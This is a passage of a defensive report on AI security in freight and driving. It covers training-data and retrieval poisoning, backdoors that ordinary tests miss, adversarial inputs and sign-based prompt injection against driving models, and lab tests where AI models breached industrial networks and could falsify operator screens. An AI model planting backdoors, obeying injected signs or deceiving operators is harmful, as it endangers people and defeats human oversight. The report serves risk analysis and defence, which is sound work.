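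There is better evidence elsewhere that poisoned training data can affect one kind of task and leave others largely unaffected. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports tests on 12 models that used 10 poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, to make the models mention a chosen entity during particular tasks. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, while the unwanted mentions appeared in only 0.47% of answers to other tasks.

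A similar attack in freight could target a screening model. Suppose a carrier uses a model to find declarations that may conceal dangerous goods, and an attacker has poisoned it to treat the Shanghai factory's cargo as harmless. If the factory declares its batteries as resins, the model doesn't flag the shipment. The attacker doesn't have to add a trigger to the paperwork, because the trigger is the factory's name, which is already there. No published experiment has tested this, but the ordinary file locations that Hu and colleagues used as triggers worked in the same way, since they appeared in the user's own requests.

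### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose the factory accounts for one shipment in 100,000, and the carrier tests its model on 10,000 shipments chosen at random. The chance that none of the tests includes the trigger is (1 − p)^n, where p is the fraction of shipments with the trigger and n is the number of tests. Here that is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%. The carrier would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of including at least one of the factory's shipments.

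Including one test shipment that contains the trigger might not be enough. If the model gets it wrong, its measured accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points, which nobody is likely to investigate. If the backdoor works only half the time, the chance that 10,000 tests never set it off rises to about 95%. And if the test shipments come from the same poisoned archive as the training data, the archive's false label will make the wrong answer count as correct.

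General ability tests are no better at detecting poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The agents never produced the attacker's command on a set of ordinary tasks. In the *PoisonForge* tests, scores on three common benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

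The carrier could do better by taking 10 declarations that it knows describe dangerous goods and testing copies of each under every shipper's name. With 5,000 shippers, this makes 50,000 tests. If the carrier looks at the results by shipper, it would notice a model that flags the goods for everyone except the Shanghai factory. This would not find a backdoor that also needs an unusual phrase in the remarks, because the tester would have to guess the phrase.

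### Files that a model looks up

An attacker can also mislead a model without changing it. Many companies connect a model to a library of documents. For each question, software finds the passages that match best and gives them to the model, which can then answer from current rules or prices without being retrained. A freight company could use such a library for dangerous-goods rules, terminal fees or approved delivery addresses.

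*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (November 2026) describes an attack on a library of building regulations. With the smallest amount of planted text, the LightRAG system cited it in all 225 attacked cases. When the researchers planted more, the planted text rose from about 22% to 42% of the references in an answer, and the attack succeeded more often.

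The model still had correct passages alongside the false ones, since its answers cited about seven genuine references at the higher level of poisoning, up from 3.5. Accuracy on questions the attacker had not targeted fell by four percentage points, but this could have been chance. A company that tested its rulebook with questions like these might therefore find nothing wrong.

When a model looks up files, the share that is poisoned seems to matter more than the number. *FORGE* (2026) reports that when agents collected documents to research a question, a fixed number of false documents had more effect if the agent retrieved fewer documents in total. In *TRIS* (2026), where the software retrieved 50 passages, attacks with one planted document never succeeded, while attacks with two succeeded 47% of the time and attacks with five succeeded 66% of the time.

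The wording of poisoned text also affects whether an attack works. *Confundo* (2026) describes a method for writing poisoned text that needed only one passage of about 32 words. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, reports that an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90% of the time with five documents per question.

Some freight files would be especially vulnerable because they hold the only record of a fact. A dangerous-goods rule may appear in several documents, but an approved address list probably has only one entry for a given warehouse. If an attacker changes that entry, the model has no correct address to compare it with. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of security agents, similarly found that one plausible file can be enough for an attack to succeed when there is little other evidence. It also notes that a single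 poisoned file can affect every agent that retrieves it, across many users and sessions.

The filter tested in *TRIS* kept the attack's success rate at 10% or less with one to five planted documents. It groups the retrieved passages into clusters, so it would probably help little with a list that has only one entry per warehouse. The company would have to check that entry against a customer contract or an earlier copy of the list.

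### An agent's stored memory

Some agents save notes from one task for use in later ones, which can turn a misleading message into a lasting false record. Suppose someone sends an agent a false email saying that the Chicago warehouse has moved, and the agent saves the new address as a note. A month later, it reads the note while planning another delivery, but the note doesn't record that the address came from an email.

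Hu and colleagues cite AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that plants a backdoor through an agent's long-term memory or reference library. They point out that such attacks require access to a part of the system that ordinary web users cannot reach. But an agent that saves notes from customers' emails would give outsiders some of that access.

The company can limit the damage by storing the sender and date with each note and deleting old notes automatically. The agent should look up delivery addresses and release rights in the booking system each time instead of relying on notes, so that an old email cannot replace the current record without anyone noticing.

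### How past shipments become poisoned data

A freight company's archive is an obvious source of training examples because it records how employees classified and routed real cargo. C.H. Robinson, for example, has software that adjusts its planning logic based on the results of past shipments. But outsiders wrote much of such an archive, and a record can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it.

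Suppose the Shanghai factory describes its batteries as resins on every shipment and no one opens the containers. Each shipment arrives without trouble, so the archive lists it as correctly classified harmless cargo. If the company trains a screening model on these records, the model may learn to treat this factory's cargo as safe. At five containers a week, the factory would supply 250 such records in 50 weeks without breaking into any system. The factory may only want to avoid the cost of shipping dangerous goods, but the effect on the model would be the same as if it had poisoned the data on purpose.

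The problem can then reinforce itself. The new model clears the factory's containers, so inspectors open fewer of them and find fewer false declarations. The next archive contains even more apparently harmless shipments from the factory, and the company uses it to train the next model.

Random inspections can break this loop, provided the model does not choose the containers. If inspectors open 1% of all containers at random, they have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99^250) of opening at least one of the factory's 250. One discovery would give the company a reason to recheck everything the factory had declared.

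Employees' corrections need the same care. If staff can overrule the model and the company trains on their decisions, a corrupt employee could teach the model to clear one shipper's cargo by repeatedly marking it as safe. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises companies to protect new data and user feedback as strictly as the original training data, and to test the model each time they add any.

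### Defences for each route

The agencies published this guidance in May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages critical infrastructure operators, among others, to review it. The table applies some of the guidance to freight and adds measures suggested by the experiments.

| Route for the poison | Main defence | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
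| Public web text in a pretrained model | Choose a developer that documents its sources and filters | Poison that the filters missed |
| A fine-tuned model from another company | Ask where its training data came from, and compare it with the original model | A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the comparison |
| Purchased training examples | Require signed datasets and check a sample of the labels | False labels that the supplier signed |
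| The company's own past shipments | Hold back a test set of inspected shipments | False declarations that no inspector found |
| Reference files | Restrict who can edit them, and compare versions | A false entry from an authorised employee |
| An agent's memory | Store the source of each note, and delete old notes | A false note from a trusted sender |

Controlling the sources matters most for data from the public web, because outsiders can alter it cheaply. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address controls what appears there. According to the NSA, an attacker could buy enough expired addresses to poison some datasets for as little as $60. The guidance advises publishers of such lists to attach a hash, a code calculated from the data that changes if the data changes. Anyone who downloads the data can then discard whatever no longer matches its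 hash.

Digital signatures do a similar job inside a company. The guidance recommends signing the original dataset, having whoever makes a change sign the new version, and stopping a training run if the database fails its check. This would expose an intruder who edited old shipment records without a valid signature, but it would miss the false description of the factory's resins. That description was there from the start, and a signature shows only that a record has not changed since someone signed it.

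The guidance also recommends separate data for training and testing. For a screening model, separate files are not enough if both come from the same archive. The carrier should build its test set from shipments that inspectors have opened and lock it before training begins.

Comparing a new model with an earlier one can reveal a change that doesn't show in the overall score. In the alert experiment, the Llama model trained on clean data dismissed 20% of the chosen employee's malicious alerts, and the poisoned model dismissed all of them. A team that ran both models on the same alerts and grouped the disagreements by employee would have seen the difference. The difference would have been less obvious for Qwen3, whose dismissal rate rose from 71% to 100%. The method fails if the earlier model learned from the same false records.

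Watching for sudden drops in accuracy is less useful against a backdoor that applies only to one small shipper. NSA suggests that a slow decline usually comes from changing conditions and that an abrupt one is more likely to mean an attack, but a backdoor for a shipper with one shipment in 100,000 would hardly change overall accuracy.

Later research has also weakened the case for one of the guidance's recommendations, adding clean training data until it outnumbers the poison. The guidance limits this advice to small numbers of poisoned examples, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that even 100 times as much clean data made little difference in fine-tuning. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken another kind of poisoning if the defender has enough trusted data.

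Clean training after the poisoning works better, though not always. Souly and colleagues cut the success rate of their Llama backdoor almost to zero by training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards. With GPT-3.5, about 100 examples that directly corrected the planted behaviour cut its success rate to below 30%, but a defender would have to know what the behaviour was. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferred answers deactivated a backdoor that had worked over 90% of the time. The same type of training had almost no effect on the backdoor Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining.

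A company that finds poisoned records should therefore remove them and retrain from a version of the model that predates them, which is safer than training the affected model a little longer. In the meantime, it can use the older version or human screeners. To do this for the Shanghai factory, the company must have kept the older version and be able to find every record from the factory, including those that employees later copied or corrected.

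## Small input changes that mislead driving models

A false delivery address can send a truck to the wrong yard, but the truck still drives normally. If a language model also helped drive it, an attacker might be able to cause a crash. Researchers have tested several attacks on driving models using recorded traffic, simulators and a small robot car, but none of these tests involved a vehicle on a public road.

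### How traffic becomes text

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, attacked a language model that predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes and where it will be over the next four seconds. The model follows the design of Peng, Guo and colleagues' *LC-LLM* (2024). An automated car could use such predictions to slow for a vehicle about to move into its lane.

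Software first describes the scene in words and numbers. A fixed message gives the model its task and the format of the answer. A second message gives the number of lanes and the speed, acceleration and past two seconds of positions of the vehicle whose motion the model must predict. It also lists the nearest vehicles in up to eight directions, with the type, speed and distance of each. The model replies with a number that stands for "keep lane", "left" or "right" and four pairs of coordinates, one for each of the next four seconds.

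Wang and Liu trained the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on 100,000 scenes from highD, a dataset of traffic recorded by a drone beside German motorways. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, describe 60 recordings from six sites near Cologne, with 110,000 vehicles and 5,600 complete lane changes in 16.5 hours. The drone filmed about 420 metres of road at 25 frames a second. About 20,000 of the vehicles are trucks, according to *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), and most of the traffic moves fast. The drone flew only in sunny, windless weather between 8 am and 5 pm, so results from highD are little evidence of how a model would perform in rain, darkness or a crowded freight yard.

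### One altered reading

Wang and Liu's attack is a false-data attack on the description of the scene. The attacker changes one number about one nearby vehicle by at most 10% and leaves the predicted vehicle's own data alone. The task is to choose the reading k and the change d that

maximise E(k, d), subject to |d| ≤ 0.1 × |s_k|,

where s_k is the true value of the reading and E is the model's prediction error after the change. Further limits keep the altered value physically plausible.

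The search does not use the model's internals. It starts with five candidate changes, combines them into new ones and keeps those that increase the error, repeating this for about ten rounds and using roughly 50 predictions per scene. It measures error against the path the vehicle actually took, which an attacker on the road would not yet know. The attacker could use the model's original prediction instead, but would still have to finish before the traffic moved on or find changes that work in many scenes.

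Wang and Liu's sample scene shows what a 10% limit allows. A car in the right-hand lane is travelling at 78.52 km/h and drifting left. In the next lane, one car is 103 metres ahead at 85.43 km/h and another is 60 metres behind at 91.84 km/h. The model predicts that the car will change lanes to the left and be 1.61 metres further left after four seconds. In the version that outputs explanations, one reason listed is that the left front is "free". In Peng and colleagues' training labels, a vehicle ahead is "free" if it is faster than the vehicle being predicted and "blocked" if slower.

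Within the limit, the attacker could report the left-front car's speed as anything from about 76.9 to 94.0 km/h. At 77 km/h it would seem slower than the predicted car, so the label would switch to "blocked" and the model might predict that the predicted car stays in its lane. Wang and Liu report no result for this change. Even if the prediction changed, the car behind would need about 16 seconds to close the gap at the stated speeds, which leaves time to react once the predicted car starts to cross the line.

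### Errors before and after the attack

On 1,000 test scenes, the attack raised the root mean square position error at four seconds, an average that gives large errors extra weight, from 0.70 to 0.90 metres, or 29%. Most of the increase was sideways, from 0.62 to 0.93 metres, and the error at one second did not change. The extra 0.31 metres is small compared with the 2.02-metre width of the car in the sample scene, but errors in some scenes may be larger than this average.

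The attack degraded the lane predictions more. Wang and Liu scored them with F1, which combines precision (how many predictions of a manoeuvre were right) with recall (how many real cases the model found). The average F1 score fell from 92 to 81 out of 100. Without the attack, the model recognised every vehicle that kept its lane. Under attack, it recognised only 76% and predicted lane changes for the rest, which could make an automated car brake unnecessarily. Recall for left lane changes fell from 89% to 75%, while recall for right lane changes stayed at 89%.

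Random changes of the same size had no clear effect (an F1 score of 91 and a position error of 0.66 metres), so ordinary sensor noise would probably not do the same damage. With a 30% limit on the change, the optimised attack cut the F1 score to 72 and raised the position error to 1.13 metres.

### Accuracy, robustness and possible defences

Wang and Liu repeated the attack on a smaller version of the model, one whose training ended early, and one that wrote out its reasoning before answering.

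| Version | Position error at four seconds, before → after | F1 score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, 7,000 training steps | 0.70 → 0.90 m | 92 → 81 |
| 13 billion parameters, 4,500 training steps | 0.71 → 0.75 m | 90 → 84 |
| 13 billion parameters, with written reasoning | 0.69 → 0.77 m | 95 → 88 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.88 → 0.89 m | 87 → 80 |

Wang and Liu conclude that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The early-stopped model supports this, since it was slightly less accurate on normal scenes and more accurate under attack. The small model is weaker evidence, because its performance fell less than the large model's mainly because it was worse on normal scenes, and the two were about equal under attack. The model with written reasoning doesn't fit a trade-off, because it had the highest F1 score in both conditions. Wang and Liu do not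 report repeated training runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

The researchers attribute the failures to longer training, which they say made the model depend too heavily on the exact values of a few readings. The search most often picked the speeds of the vehicles directly ahead, left-front and right-front, and the distances to the vehicles behind and left-front. In the model with written reasoning, the damage was spread over more readings. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since the researchers did not examine the model's internal workings. The sharp line between "free" and "blocked" could also contribute to the failures, but the version trained to state those labels lost less accuracy than the version without them.

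Early stopping needs no extra computing, whereas written reasoning needs more for every prediction. Wang and Liu also suggest checking the most vulnerable inputs, but did not test this. In the sample scene, a false speed of 77 km/h would put the left-front car 4.7 metres short of its true position after two seconds. Software that compared the reported speed with successive distance measurements might detect the error, unless the attacker had altered the distances too.

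### A backdoor in driving decisions

An attacker who controls a model's training can plant a backdoor instead of searching for a weak point in each scene. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who trains a driving model with a backdoor and publishes it for others to use. It tests GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2, all now old, on simulated motorway scenes and on street scenes from the nuScenes dataset. The planted behaviours were making a wrong lane change and driving into an obstacle.

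The attack worked every time when the trigger was a phrase in the model's input, but the attacker would need access to the vehicle's software to insert the phrase. When the trigger was a situation on the road, which someone could arrange without that access, the success rate ranged from 36% to 100% and averaged 78.2%.

The phrase backdoors were hard to detect because they lowered accuracy on normal scenes by at most 2.4 percentage points compared with clean training. The situation backdoors were easier to detect. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the motorway scenes was 78%, compared with 100% after clean training. On the same scenes, PaLM2 responded to the trigger every time, but it also misbehaved in 42% of similar scenes that should not have activated the backdoor. A buyer who tested small variations of ordinary scenes would have a fair chance of noticing this kind of backdoor.

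Jiao and colleagues also tried deleting the ten most unusual words from each input. In one test, this cut the phrase trigger's success rate from 100% to 24%, but normal accuracy fell from 74% to 64% and each decision took nearly eight times as long. Deleting words barely affected the situation trigger, which contains no unusual words. These models were not fit to drive even without a backdoor, since the cleanly trained versions chose correctly in only 70% to 74% of the nuScenes scenes.

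Researchers have since developed other triggers. The attack in *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) works only when a visual mark and an expression in a second language appear together, which should make accidental activation rarer. *BadDreamer* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that predicts video rather than text. Poisoned clips train the model to predict a clear road when a particular kind of road user is in view, and a separate module plans the vehicle's path from that prediction.

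### Misleading signs

Vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, can read words in a camera image and treat them as instructions. An attacker can therefore attempt prompt injection with a printed sign instead of a document, without access to the vehicle or the model's training.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs with a small robot car. Another robot was directly in its path, so the right decision was to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly decided to proceed in 4.28% of cases without a sign, 87.76% with a sign on the robot ahead, and 92.50% with a sign beside that robot. InternVL, an open model, made the same mistake in 17.40%, 54.29% and 42.14% of cases, respectively. Burbano and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it reads text better.

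GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but the model still chose to proceed because of the sign. The general-purpose models had no special training for driving. The researchers had optimised the signs' wording and appearance beforehand, and some simpler signs had failed in their earlier trials.

Ignoring all text would stop the attack, but the vehicle would then also ignore a road worker's handheld sign. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests on edited street pictures in which an unprotected model turned because of a roadside advertisement in one picture and drove past a genuine road-closure sign in another. The paper's proposed defence compares the text with the rest of the scene, such as people or obstacles. Burbano and colleagues similarly argue that a vehicle has to judge whether an instruction fits the surroundings.

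### Garbled text and NVIDIA's Alpamayo

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, which take camera images and a short text, write out their reasoning and produce a path. The test left the images alone and changed only the surface of the text, for example its capitalisation, spelling or word order. Faulty speech recognition could introduce similar errors without an attacker.

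In 50 simulated drives, the garbled text pushed the vehicle significantly off its expected path in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. A run counted as a success for the attacker if the extra deviation stayed above a threshold for long enough, so these figures are not crash rates. The changes also led to more collisions, driving off the road and driving in the wrong lane.

The researchers used a random corruption at each step and did not search for the worst one. Random changes had almost no effect in Wang and Liu's experiment, but that experiment used a different model and scored each prediction separately. In the simulator, each wrong movement changes what the cameras show next, so small errors can build up, which separate predictions cannot show.

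On recorded scenes, a simple program that standardises the text and corrects words against a short list reduced the success rate of attacks on the model's overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8% and added almost no delay. It would not stop a misleading sign or a false instruction that is spelled correctly.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also found only a weak link between Alpamayo's written reasoning and its path. Either could change while the other hardly did. Training a model to write out its reasoning may still make it more robust, as in Wang and Liu's test, but a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the vehicle will act sensibly.

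### Language models in vehicles on sale

NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo, a family of open-source models and tools that carmakers can use to develop autonomous vehicles. Teymoorianfard and colleagues ran the models in simulation and do not report whether any vehicle on sale uses them. Their results therefore give carmakers reason to test their own systems, but cannot establish how often cars now in service would fail.

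Wang and Liu's 2025 industry review mostly describes other uses. Tesla and General Motors were experimenting with assistants that talk to the driver, and the British company Wayve had a prototype, Lingo-1, that explains driving decisions in ordinary language. An assistant that only talks can distract or misinform a driver but cannot steer the vehicle. None of the experiments shows that a language model influences steering or braking in a car or truck on sale or in service in 2026.

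### What a crash would require

An attacker first needs access to the model's inputs or its training. The experiments differ widely in what access the attacker has and in how close they came to moving a vehicle.

| Experiment | What the attacker must reach | What the model's output did |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Liu | A sensor reading or radio message about a nearby vehicle | Produced predictions that the researchers compared with recorded traffic |
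| Jiao and colleagues | The model's training, plus its live input or the roadside | Produced decisions on simulated and recorded scenes |
| Burbano and colleagues | A spot in the camera's view | Produced decisions from a robot car's camera pictures |
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | The text given to the driving model | Steered a simulated car |

Wang and Liu assume that an attacker could deceive a sensor or tamper with messages between vehicles, but they carried out neither attack. An attack with a printed sign is the easiest to carry out, since anyone can stand beside a road with one.

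The wrong output must also change how the vehicle drives for long enough to matter. A lane-change prediction is only one input to a planner, which might give it little weight. The system would also make new predictions as the traffic moved, so the attacker would have to keep the false reading in place or cause an error at a moment when even a brief one would be dangerous.

Finally, an attack works only if nothing else stops the vehicle in time. In the robot-car test, a brake that relied only on measured distance would have stopped for the robot ahead regardless of the sign. A brake that used the same falsified distance as the language model would help much less. The experiments measured how models respond to bad inputs, and none tested a production vehicle with its own emergency braking.

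## From an office intrusion to ships, cranes and gates

A container terminal can stop working when its office computers lose the records, even if every crane works. It can also stop, or become dangerous, when an intruder reaches the operational technology that runs the cranes. The attacks on companies and ships described below were real, but no account of them mentions a freight company's language model. The evidence that AI can reach industrial equipment comes from laboratory tests that used AI models as the attacker.

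### When the records disappear

The malicious software NotPetya spread around the world in 2017 and hit the shipping company Maersk, though it was not built to attack shipping companies. According to The Maritime Executive's *The VL Prosperity Breach*, it moved through Maersk's office systems and stopped operations at container terminals worldwide, because those systems scheduled and tracked every physical move a terminal made. The attack cost Maersk between $250 million and $300 million, although the magazine describes no damage to cranes.

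Working cranes alone would not get the battery shipment to Chicago. A crane at Los Angeles–Long Beach could still lift the container, but its operator would not know which stack to put it in. At the gate, staff would have no list to check a driver's pickup number against. They could turn the driver away or hand over a container on trust, which would make cargo theft easier.

Some work might continue on paper, but recovery would then go on after the computers were back, because staff would have to enter those moves by hand before the records matched the yard again. If a terminal normally makes 120 container moves an hour and manages a quarter of that without its software (both figures are invented), staff would have 720 moves to enter after a 24-hour outage.

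Much of the disruption from an office intrusion depends on whether staff can take over by hand. In 2022, ransomware disrupted the office networks of the fuel-storage company Oiltanking and its sister company Mabanaft for several days. The Maritime Executive reports that their automated tank loading had no manual fallback, and Shell had to reroute oil deliveries to other depots. In 2021, by contrast, intruders compromised a web server at the Port of Houston Authority without affecting any operational data or systems. The magazine credits the port's security plan, but one case is weak evidence that the plan made the difference.

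A freight agent could cause a smaller version of the Maersk failure. If it had permission to edit every booking, a prompt injection might make it cancel or overwrite thousands. But if the agent could only edit bookings, the attack could not spread between computers as NotPetya did, and the company could restore the records from a backup that the agent could not alter.

### Booz Allen's tests on industrial equipment

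An intruder who wants to move a crane has to get from the business network to the equipment several levels below it in the Purdue model. On 6 October 2026, the US consulting and technology firm Booz Allen Hamilton published tests of whether AI models could do this. Two detailed accounts are Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) and, in Greek, InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

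The firm used an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a factory. It had hundreds of devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor and a robotic arm, and its network had separate corporate, intermediate and production zones. The operators told the models where the sections of the network began and ended but gave them no source code or engineering documents. Help Net Security reports that the models got nothing else, whereas InfoCom mentions that they also got general directions, which can narrow a model's search.

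The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In a separate test, an agent found the robotic arm, gained administrator rights, mapped the arm's protected zones and movement limits, and moved it within minutes.

The test of the supervisory software, which operators use to monitor and control a plant, is probably the most relevant to a port. A model first altered the wrong version of the operators' display. When the screens did not change, it found the version in use and took over the screens. It also found that one server had open, authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Whoever controlled that server could send commands to the controllers while changing what the operators saw.

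If a terminal supervised its cranes through a similar server, an intruder on that server would not have to break into each crane separately. The model wrote that it could make "the operator screens lie". Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that the model inferred this, and that the test did not show false measurements deceiving a real operator.

Few of the techniques were new. The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own communication methods, as a skilled engineer could. But they worked faster, combining in one run work that used to take several specialists days. If an alarm sounded when an intruder crossed a terminal's outer boundary, and an engineer needed 20 minutes to respond (an invented figure), a model as fast as the one in the 16-minute run would already be in the control zone by the time the engineer responded.

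The laboratory's firewalls, security software and network segmentation delayed or blocked some actions. Segmentation divides a network into zones so that access to one does not give access to the others. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. In other cases, the models changed their method or found another route.

### Limits of the laboratory tests

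People approved every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect, so the tests did not show an AI model attacking a plant on its own. This approval step could bias the results in either direction. A criminal would not have to wait for approval and might be faster, but an experienced reviewer could stop a model before it broke something or was detected. Neither Help Net Security nor InfoCom reports how often the reviewers refused, or whether the 16 minutes include time spent waiting for them.

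Neither account gives the number of attempts, so the result of eight out of eight is also weak evidence of reliability. A model that succeeded in only 20% of attempts would have about a 91% chance of meeting all eight objectives if it had 20 independent attempts at each. An intruder in a working terminal might not get 20 attempts before someone noticed.

Booz Allen did not name the models. InfoCom, citing The Register, reports that there were two, both from leading developers. Without the names, outsiders can't repeat the tests or judge whether ordinary criminals could get the same models.

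The company also chose the objectives and the laboratory, where default passwords worked. It calls its findings preliminary and acknowledges that the consequences at a real site would depend on the layout, equipment, mechanical safeguards and the attacker's access. A port has some of the same types of controller as a factory, but it also has crane operators and yard staff who may notice a machine moving when it shouldn't.

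Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the October results. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* advertises a service that monitors industrial networks for threats, and in a separate release it promoted a defence product alongside an earlier report on AI attackers. This interest is a good reason to want the independent replication that Eurasia Review calls for, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

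The earlier report, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), covers a different experiment, in which 18 American and Chinese models attacked a corporate network. Only Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed the intrusion unaided, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen then connected the 15th-ranked model to an attack harness, software that supports a model during an attack, and that model matched the top-ranked one. If the October models had similar help, the software may have contributed as much to their results as the models did.

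### Evidence from outside Booz Allen

Alias Robotics' *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI security tool finished in the top ten of a competition set in simulated industrial environments. Dragos, an industrial security firm, ran the competition, so this evidence comes from a setting that Booz Allen did not design. The result suggests that AI can help with some industrial security problems, but the claim comes from the tool's maker. Competitors also solve set challenges, so the result does not show how quickly a model could cross a working terminal's network.

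A real intrusion in Mexico achieved less than the laboratory models did. Help Net Security reports that in May 2026 Dragos described an attacker who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a possible route to operational technology. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI did not create any new exploits, but it reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan the approach.

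Other attackers have caused physical disruption without any known help from AI. Over about six months in 2026, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of service for four days.

### The tanker intrusions of 2026

Intruders also got into the networks of ships at sea. On 21 August 2026, the US Coast Guard and the FBI boarded the VL Prosperity, a 333-metre tanker carrying about 2.3 million barrels of crude oil from Egypt to Galveston, Texas. Investigators spent four days aboard. On 24 August, the agencies boarded the Kohaku, a smaller liquefied petroleum gas tanker, in the Gulf of Mexico.

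It is less clear how far the intruders got. The only source The Maritime Executive gives for the claim that they reached the VL Prosperity's propulsion, navigation and cargo systems is Iranian state media. In October, Bloomberg's *Hackers Breached Propulsion System of US-Bound Oil Tanker* supported part of that claim, citing unnamed US officials. Mondaq's *Recent Cyber Incidents Underscore The Need For Maritime Cybersecurity Compliance* also describes a liquefied natural gas carrier whose crew lost access to some control systems near Italy.

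| Claim | Who makes it | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious activity affected the networks of the two Texas-bound tankers | The Coast Guard and the FBI | Confirmed |
| Outsiders had temporary access to the VL Prosperity's propulsion system | Unnamed US officials | Reported by Bloomberg, without official confirmation |
| Attackers manipulated the VL Prosperity's engine speed, cooling and fuel | Foreign media | Unconfirmed |
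| Attackers interfered with pressure controls on the gas carrier | Crew members | Unverified |
| Iran was responsible for the tanker attacks | Nobody in an official finding | Under investigation |

Access to the propulsion system would be serious even if the intruders never used it. The officials did not know how long the access lasted or what it would have allowed the intruders to control. The FBI said there were no reports of operational disruptions, danger to the crews or environmental damage. Bloomberg had reported earlier that the VL Prosperity lost communications before the boarding, so the intrusion may have had some effect even if the ship kept running normally.

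The evidence of an attack on the gas carrier is weaker. Bloomberg's *Another Tanker Suffers Failure as Crew Suspect Cyber Attack* (2026) reports that the crew suspected an attack. Italian authorities said the master had reported a malfunction in the cargo-monitoring systems, but they could not determine its cause. It could have been an ordinary fault, and news of the other two ships would have made any crew more likely to suspect an attack.

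Schappert (2026), in *Coast Guard, FBI called in after hackers hit two Texas-bound oil tankers*, reported in September that officials were investigating a possible link to Iran. In October, officials were still trying to establish who was responsible. *The Tanker Cyberattacks and the Exposed Merchant Fleet*, a blog article, notes that Iran's Mehr news agency published the story on 20 August, the day before the Coast Guard boarded the VL Prosperity. The timing proves little, because the agency might have heard from a crew member or someone at the shipping company rather than from the attackers.

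The cases show why a ship's office and engine room may be less separate than they appear on a network diagram. On modern commercial ships, propulsion, navigation, ballast and cargo systems are often networked and accessible from the internet, according to Mondaq. Svante Einarsson, head of cyber security at the ship advisory firm DNV, told Bloomberg that the worst case for a large ship with hazardous cargo would be losing some functions in an attack, but that most crews can fall back on other systems. Crews must first realise that the main system is wrong, and a false display could delay that.

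### Where a company's own model could connect the networks

In Booz Allen's tests, an AI model carried out the intrusion. A freight company could also open a path to its equipment by giving its own model access, and it would have a business reason to do so. The IEEE Computer Society says useful industrial agents need data to move freely among equipment, control systems and analytics. For example, an agent that combined crane vibration readings with repair histories might predict a failure that neither would reveal alone.

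Reading such data is much less dangerous than sending changes back. SANS, a security training organisation, announced that an October presentation of survey data would cover the risks of cloud-connected AI with "write-back access to control systems". The announcement mentions AI systems already connected to control systems but gives no example from a port or freight company, so the three paths below are plausible rather than observed.

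The most direct path would be a maintenance assistant with remote access. Suppose a terminal's technicians use an assistant that reads fault reports and manuals and can connect to a crane's controller. An attacker who could alter a fault report might add the false statement that a position sensor is broken and its readings should be ignored. A technician can check the sensor before acting if the assistant can only give advice, but an assistant that can change settings could act on the false statement and affect the crane without the attacker having to steal a password.

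The crane's built-in limits would still apply unless the assistant had permission to change them. The danger would be greatest if it had that permission. CISA and its partner agencies list the bypassing of safety processes among the risks of using AI with operational technology.

A yard planner that issues crane jobs would give an attacker a path from office systems to the cranes even if it worked as intended. If it acted on a false cargo record, the crane would receive a valid job from an authorised system, so intrusion-detection software on the control network would detect nothing unusual. The attacker could also block the yard by falsely reporting that stacks were full.

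Gates are similar, since an agent that can reassign the right to collect a container can get the gate opened for the wrong driver without any connection to the barrier. The equipment's own safeguards offer little protection, because opening for a driver recorded as authorised is safe for the machinery.

The third possible path runs through a vendor's cloud service. A crane manufacturer might use a language model to analyse data from many terminals. If data can only leave the terminal, a misled model can at worst give bad advice. If the vendor can also send new settings back, one hijacked account or misled agent could affect every customer that accepts those settings automatically. Many companies can depend on the same supplier. A 2023 ransomware attack on DNV reached fleet-management software used across thousands of vessels, according to The Maritime Executive, though this is not evidence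 that anyone gained control of a ship's equipment.

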